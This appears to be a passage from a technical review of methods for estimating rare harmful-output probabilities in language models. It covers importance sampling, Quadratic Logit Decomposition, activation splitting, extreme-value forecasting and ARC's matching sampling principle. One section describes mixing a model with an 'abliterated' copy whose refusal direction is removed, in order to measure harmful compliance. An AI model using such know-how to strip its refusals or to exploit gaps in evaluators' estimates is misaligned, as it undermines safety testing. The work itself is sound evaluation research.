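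In poker, the method has exact probabilities, outcomes that vary in almost every hand, and a value function that can be trained through as much self-play as necessary. Language models also have exact probabilities, but self-play against a simulated user would hardly ever produce a failure that occurs once in 100,000 runs, so there would be almost no data on failures to train the value function. Averaging over hidden information is also harder, because a model's hidden reasoning before an answer can take far too many forms to list, compared with only 1,326 possible combinations of two private cards.

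Evaluators have used AIVAT on language models that play poker. *PokerSkill* (2026) reports a roughly thirtyfold reduction in variance, which makes 5,000 hands as informative as 150,000. The control variate comes from a reference strategy for poker and uses none of the language model's internals. This suggests that evaluators can also correct for luck outside games, without any access to the model, if the test environment draws its own random events, such as a failed tool call or a delayed message.

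### Choosing the value function

The unbiasedness proof holds for any value function that does not depend on the hands being evaluated. Kim and Sandholm (2026) show the effect of violating this condition in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*. They used 10,000 published hands from an experiment in which the poker program Pluribus played against professionals, and treated the value of every position as a free parameter.

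Choosing the values that minimised the variance in the sample made all 14 players appear to win more than 2,000 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of two forced bets) per hand. Players regard a rate of 100 as immense, and they cannot all win, because one player's winnings are another's losses. Yet the results looked precise, with standard errors as low as 25. Tuning the values to produce a desired conclusion made it possible to "prove" either that every player had won or that every player had lost, both with overwhelming statistical significance. The paper concludes that the evaluator should fix the value function before seeing the data.

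The same data show how much the choice matters in honest use. By plain counting, Pluribus lost 70 units per hand, with a standard error of 88. Correcting only for the cards, with a linear value function, lowered the error to 85. AIVAT, which used the program's own strategy and self-play values, estimated a win of 48 units per hand with an error of 25. Reducing the error from 88 to 25 by plain counting would take about twelve times as many hands. The two corrections used different value functions, so the difference between their errors doesn't come only from knowing the strategy.

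Kim and Sandholm's learned value function at first raised the error to 99, even though they trained and applied it on separate parts of the data. They lowered the error to 75 by giving less weight to hands where its estimates were uncertain. They describe this as a 43% saving in hands, but the saving is about 27% compared with plain counting.

Such weights can introduce a bias equal to the covariance between the weights and the estimates, divided by the average weight. Kim and Sandholm estimated this bias at 3 units in their data, which is small compared with an error of 75. It could be severe for rare failures, because the runs a predictor is least certain about are often the suspicious ones. If every failure received half the usual weight, the estimated failure rate would be about half the true rate.

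*AV-AIVAT* (2026) keeps updating the value function during an evaluation, but corrects each hand using a version trained only on earlier hands, so the corrections still average zero. An evaluator of language models could update a probe or a potential in the same way, applying each new version only to runs the model has not yet generated.

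## Estimates that extrapolate from internals

A surrogate that only adjusts an average of real outcomes can add noise but not bias. However, this approach is useful only if the sample contains some failures. If a failure occurs once in a billion runs, an evaluator who can do only 100,000 runs will almost certainly see none, and may have no altered model that fails often enough to serve as a proposal. Some researchers therefore estimate the rate from runs that did not fail, or from altered models that do fail, and extrapolate the pattern they find to the original model. These estimates usually vary much less than a plain count, but they can be wrong by orders of magnitude if the pattern doesn't continue.

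### Low-probability estimation

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) named this problem low-probability estimation and compared four methods on small language models with one, two or four layers. They drew each input token independently at random, for example from common English words or from hexadecimal characters. The model then output the token with the highest logit, the score that its last layer gives each possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. Each method estimated how often the model would output one particular token.

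The target tokens had true probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each method could use about 65,000 runs per token, so plain sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

Two of the methods use importance sampling and calculate which changes to the input would raise the target's logit. One samples the token at each position independently, favouring tokens that raise the logit. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, replacing one token at a time, so it can find tokens that raise the logit only in combination.

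Wu and Hilton call the other two methods activation extrapolation, because they never search for an input that produces the target. Gaussian Logit Difference records how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit, treats this gap as normally distributed and calculates the chance that it closes. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) recombines activations from different runs.

The table gives the average Itakura–Saito loss over eight input distributions. Lower is better, and the best constant guess stands in for plain sampling.

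| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did better than extrapolation, and both beat plain sampling, although Gaussian Logit Difference did so only narrowly. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton rescaled every method's estimates with a formula that also replaced zeros with a small positive number. They fitted the formula to the true probabilities of other tokens, so an evaluator who doesn't know any true probabilities can't do the same.

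Extrapolation still has some advantages. QLD uses the same runs for all 256 target tokens, whereas the importance samplers need new runs for each. According to ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, both extrapolation methods would also work unchanged for inputs whose tokens are not independent. Extrapolation may also work when nobody can find a failing input. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a given hash is practically impossible, but treating the outputs as random gives an estimate of that hash's probability.

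The task is much simpler than measuring harm. As Wu and Hilton acknowledge, a developer worried about a single token could just block it.

### Quadratic Logit Decomposition

QLD works on the activation that the model multiplies by its last weight matrix to get the logits. It has six steps:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record this activation each time.
2. Shift and rescale the recorded activations so that every direction has mean 0 and variance 1, and perpendicular directions are uncorrelated. Statisticians call this whitening.
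3. Find the shortest whitened activation that would put the target token on top, and note its direction.
4. Split each recorded activation into a, the part along that direction, and b, everything else.
5. Add the a from every run to the b from every run, which gives n² synthetic activations.
6. Report the share of synthetic activations for which the target token comes out on top.

With 65,536 runs, this gives 4.3 billion combinations. For any given b, the values of a that put the target on top form a single interval, so the program sorts the a's once and looks up how many fall into each b's interval instead of testing every combination.

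If a and b are independent, the expected number of hits among the combinations is n²p, which reaches 1 when n is about $1/\sqrt{p}$. For p = $10^{-9}$, that is about 32,000 runs instead of a billion. But the full gain requires a and b to contribute equally to the outcome. If only a matters, no combination is a hit unless some run already had a large enough a, so QLD does no better than counting. In an example by Wu and Hilton where b counts twice as much as a, QLD needs about $p^{-5/9}$ runs, or about 100,000 for the same p.

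Whitening makes a and b uncorrelated, but not independent. Suppose the target ranks first only when a and b are both extreme, and each is extreme in one run in 10,000. QLD will estimate the target's probability as about $10^{-8}$. If a and b are never extreme in the same run, the true probability is zero. If the same odd inputs tend to make both extreme, so that this happens once in a million runs, the true probability is 100 times higher than the estimate. A sample of 65,536 runs would then contain no such run about 94% of the time.

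Wu and Hilton found signs of this bias when they gave QLD many more runs. Its estimates improved but levelled off while still less accurate than importance sampling. They attribute the remaining error to the independence assumption, because more runs reduce the noise and make up for an uneven split between a and b. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* later fixed a bug in the public QLD code, which improved the results, but still found QLD's estimates systematically too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

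### Splitting in activation space

The same paper, from July 2026, proposes a multilevel method that works directly on activations. Its score is the target's logit minus the highest other logit, so the target has the highest logit when the score reaches zero.

The method starts with 2,000 recorded activations and sets a level that 40% of their scores exceed. It discards the activations below that level and copies the rest until there are 2,000 again. It then moves each copy in 900 small random steps, rejecting any step that takes the score below the current level. It repeats this process with higher levels until the level reaches zero. Each full level multiplies the estimate by 0.4, so estimating a probability of $10^{-9}$ takes about 23 levels.

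The random steps could easily lead to activations that the model would never produce. To prevent this, the researchers fit a probability distribution to 65,536 whitened activations and accept or reject steps according to how probable the new activation is. They use a Student's t distribution in each direction, which gives extreme values more probability than a normal distribution does. The method therefore estimates the probability of the event under the fitted distribution, which may differ from its probability under real inputs.

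This table uses the Shifted-Power Bregman loss at α = 1.5, which treats over- and underestimates about equally. Lower is again better.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 225 | 443 | 707 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 456 | 453 | 380 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| Splitting in activation space | 17 | 51 | 28 |

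The importance samplers now rank last because this comparison scores the raw estimates, and theirs are often zero for the rarest tokens. Splitting did best in the one- and four-layer models and about as well as QLD in the two-layer model. Its advantage came from the rarest tokens, and QLD was more accurate in the two- and four-layer models for tokens with probabilities above about $5 \times 10^{-7}$. Splitting also takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD for each token.

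Repeating either method on the same token gives almost the same answer, whether or not that answer is right. The researchers ran both methods five times on each of 264 tokens and measured the errors in orders of magnitude. Nearly all of the variance in the errors came from differences between tokens, and differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2%. An evaluator who judged accuracy by repeating the estimate would therefore be far too confident.

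Much of the bias in the splitting estimates seems to come from the fitted distribution. The researchers tested this on 12 tokens with hexadecimal inputs in the two-layer model. With a normal distribution, 92% of the estimates were at least a thousand times too low. The share fell to 50% with a t distribution with ten degrees of freedom, 8% with five (the setting in the main experiments) and 0% with three, which has the heaviest tails. The choice of distribution made little difference for the two other input distributions they tested.

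They chose the type of distribution using tokens with probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-3}$, which are common enough to count. An evaluator could do the same, but a distribution that fits moderately rare events may not fit much rarer ones. Some of the extreme activations may also be impossible for any text to produce.

### Mixing a model with a less safe version

Pernice and Aranguri extrapolate from altered models in which failures are common. They combine Qwen 3 4B with an "abliterated" copy, which lacks the direction in its activations that leads the model to refuse requests. They leave both sets of weights as they are and mix the two models' logits at every token:

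$$\ell_\alpha = \alpha\,\ell_{\text{original}} + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{abliterated}}$$

At α = 0 this is the abliterated model, and at α = 1 it is the original.

For each harmful request, they start at α = 0.95 and lower α in steps of 0.05, sampling ten answers each time, until at least half comply. Then they raise α, sampling up to 100 answers at each step, until none complies. They fit a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate and extend it to α = 1.

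Suppose 30% of answers comply at α = 0.5 and 3% at α = 0.7. The rate falls tenfold for every 0.2 increase in α, so the line predicts about 0.095% at α = 1. Small samples can make this prediction noisy. If the second rate came from 100 answers, 2 or 5 compliant answers instead of 3 would give predictions of 0.034% or 0.34%. The method fits more than two points, which reduces this noise.

A straight line makes sense if compliance depends on a single choice, such as whether the answer opens with "Sure" or "Sorry". Mixing the logits makes the log-odds of that choice change linearly with α, and small probabilities are almost equal to their odds. The line can fail when there are several routes to harm. Suppose one route has a probability of 0.5 in the abliterated model and 0.0000005 in the original, while another has 0.001 and 0.0001. With 100 answers at each step, the evaluator would mostly see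 the first route, and the line would end near 0.0000005. The true rate would be about 0.0001, which is 200 times higher. Importance sampling could miss the second route too, but its estimates would still be right on average over many repetitions.

Pernice and Aranguri report that their method needs up to 30 times fewer answers than plain sampling. This figure measures how well the method ranks requests. They took requests from the HarmBench benchmark that the original model never complied with in 100 attempts, and split them by whether it complied at least once in 100,000. Measured by the area under the ROC curve, the method separated the two groups as well as plain sampling did with up to 30 times as many answers. Multiplying every estimated rate by ten would leave this area unchanged, so the figure does not show how accurate the estimated rates are.

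Pernice and Aranguri's method also beat importance sampling, but they used the abliterated model as the proposal for the entire answer. They did not compare it with the method of Angell and colleagues, who kept the weights more even by switching back to the original model after a few tokens. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the evaluator needs another model in which the behaviour is more common, and that the straight-line relationship is an empirical finding that may not hold elsewhere.

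### Forecasting from query samples

A trend across prompts can also reveal failures too rare to appear in a test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the failure probabilities $p_i$ of a few hundred prompts to forecast the highest $p_i$ among tens of thousands. In most of their experiments on dangerous substances, they chose one specific harmful sentence for each substance and used next-token probabilities to compute how likely the model was to write it, without sampling any answers.

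Let Q(n) be the failure probability that one prompt in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for large n

$$-\log Q(n) = c\,n^{-k}$$

Jones and colleagues estimate c and k from the ten highest values in the test.

For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has a failure probability above $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has a probability above $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each further tenfold increase in rarity, one prompt in 10,000 will exceed 0.002 and one in 100,000 will exceed 0.017. The overall failure rate is then about 0.0000013, and about nine tenths of it comes from prompts rarer than one in 1,000, so a test with 1,000 prompts would miss most of the risk.

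The tests covered several Claude models and 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all of the prompts' transformed probabilities. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts were very far off.

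In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would fail more than half the time. Measuring small values of $p_i$ this way takes many answers per prompt, so they suggest using importance sampling. Angell and colleagues later used their own importance-sampling estimates for this kind of forecast.

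The forecasts depend on ten prompts, so another sample can give quite a different answer. They also assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, which won't hold if attackers adapt to the model. Pernice and Aranguri point out that the trend may mostly reflect differences between the prompts in a dataset, whereas their own method deals with the randomness in a model's answers to a fixed prompt.

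### The matching sampling principle

ARC, where Wu and Hilton did their work, hopes to replace fitted trends with deductions from a network's structure. ARC's *Competing with sampling* details the matching sampling principle. Let M be a network's output on a random input and ε a tolerance. Averaging M over 1/ε² random inputs estimates its mean with a mean squared error of ε²Var(M). ARC conjectures that for every architecture, some algorithm can match or beat this error in about the same time, given the weights and an explanation of their structure that is not much longer than the weights.

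The explanation could contain the answer, which would make the estimate trivial. To prevent this, the full statement gives the network a second, randomly chosen input and requires the algorithm to estimate the average output with that input fixed. Another version requires a procedure that can build the explanation during training, in about the time that training takes.

The algorithm also has to be "mechanistic". ARC does not define this term formally, but it roughly means that the estimate follows from the network's structure, without assuming that tested inputs are representative. Suppose the known structure suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs the algorithm tries. With $2^n$ possible inputs, a mechanistic estimate would be $100/2^n$, while a sampling estimate would be 1. ARC believes that if the output is always 1, a short explanation of this exists,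 and the algorithm should receive it.

ARC expects that an algorithm that matches sampling on every network would do far better on highly structured networks. Its example is a detector that reports a catastrophe only when all three of its conditions hold. If the conditions are independent and each has a probability of one in a million, the probability of a catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. An evaluator could estimate this from about three million samples, whereas plain sampling would need about $10^{18}$.

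Three million samples would give only a rough figure. For a relative standard error of 10%, the evaluator would need to see each condition about 300 times, which takes 300 million runs if each run checks all three. This is still a tiny fraction of the $10^{20}$ runs that plain counting would take. But the estimate assumes that the conditions are independent. If a shared cause makes all three hold once in a billion runs, the true probability is a billion times higher than the estimate, and there is about a 74% chance that 300 million runs would contain no example of it. ARC's explanation of the network's structure would have to rule out such causes.

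So far, the best evidence for the principle comes from wide networks with random weights. Wu and colleagues tested cumulant propagation on rare events by making the last layer output 1 if its input exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. The networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons, and the method used about as much compute as 5,695 plain runs. Its relative error was below 30% even when the probability was 100 times lower than 1/5,695. At that probability, plain sampling would need about a thousand times as much compute for the same precision. The method beat every alternative they tested until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/5,695.

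Wu and colleagues suggest extending the method to trained networks by treating the weights as partly structured and partly random. They expect that finding the structure will require access to the training process. They call the broader conjecture bold. It would imply, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

ARC also wants to train models to lower the estimated probability of catastrophe. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding inputs that cause failures and training on them. Training against an estimate that needs no such inputs could also reduce the risk of failures that nobody has triggered.

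### Combining extrapolation with labelled runs

A control variate requires a signal value for every run, so the evaluator can compare the labelled runs with all runs. QLD, splitting and cumulant propagation each give a single number for the whole distribution. Because that number doesn't vary between runs, it has no correlation with failure and cannot cancel sampling noise.

The evaluator could instead take a weighted average of the extrapolated number and the plain count. If the extrapolated number has a bias of b, the weight that minimises the squared error is about

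$$\frac{p/n}{p/n + b^2}$$

But nobody knows b, and runs without failures provide very little information about it. By the rule of three, a million labelled runs without a failure rule out rates above about 0.000003, so they are compatible with both a method that estimates $10^{-7}$ and one that estimates $10^{-9}$. Ruling out $10^{-7}$ would take 30 million labelled runs without a failure, and extrapolation is meant to avoid the need for so many. The evaluator can test a method on more common failures, as the researchers did, but its bias may be different for rarer ones.

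Some of these methods can give a separate prediction for each run. For each recorded b, QLD calculates the share of a's that would make the target the top token, then averages these shares to get its final estimate. The share for each b could serve as the signal for the run that produced it, provided the a's come from other runs. If the independence assumption were false, the signal would then be less useful, but this would not bias the corrected estimate. The signal would be pointless for the token task, because the top token is itself the label. To use this approach for harm, the evaluator would need an event in the activations that tends to accompany harmful answers, such as a high probe score.

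Mixing logits gives an estimate of $p_i$ for each prompt, which is subject to the prompt-only limit when used as a control variate. The estimate is probably more useful for deciding which prompts to run more often, and Pernice and Aranguri's ranking results directly support this use.

An extrapolated flag rate could also serve as the control mean when flags are too rare to count. If the labelled runs contain no failures and no flags, the corrected estimate is β times the extrapolated flag rate. Overstating that rate tenfold therefore inflates the estimated failure rate tenfold.
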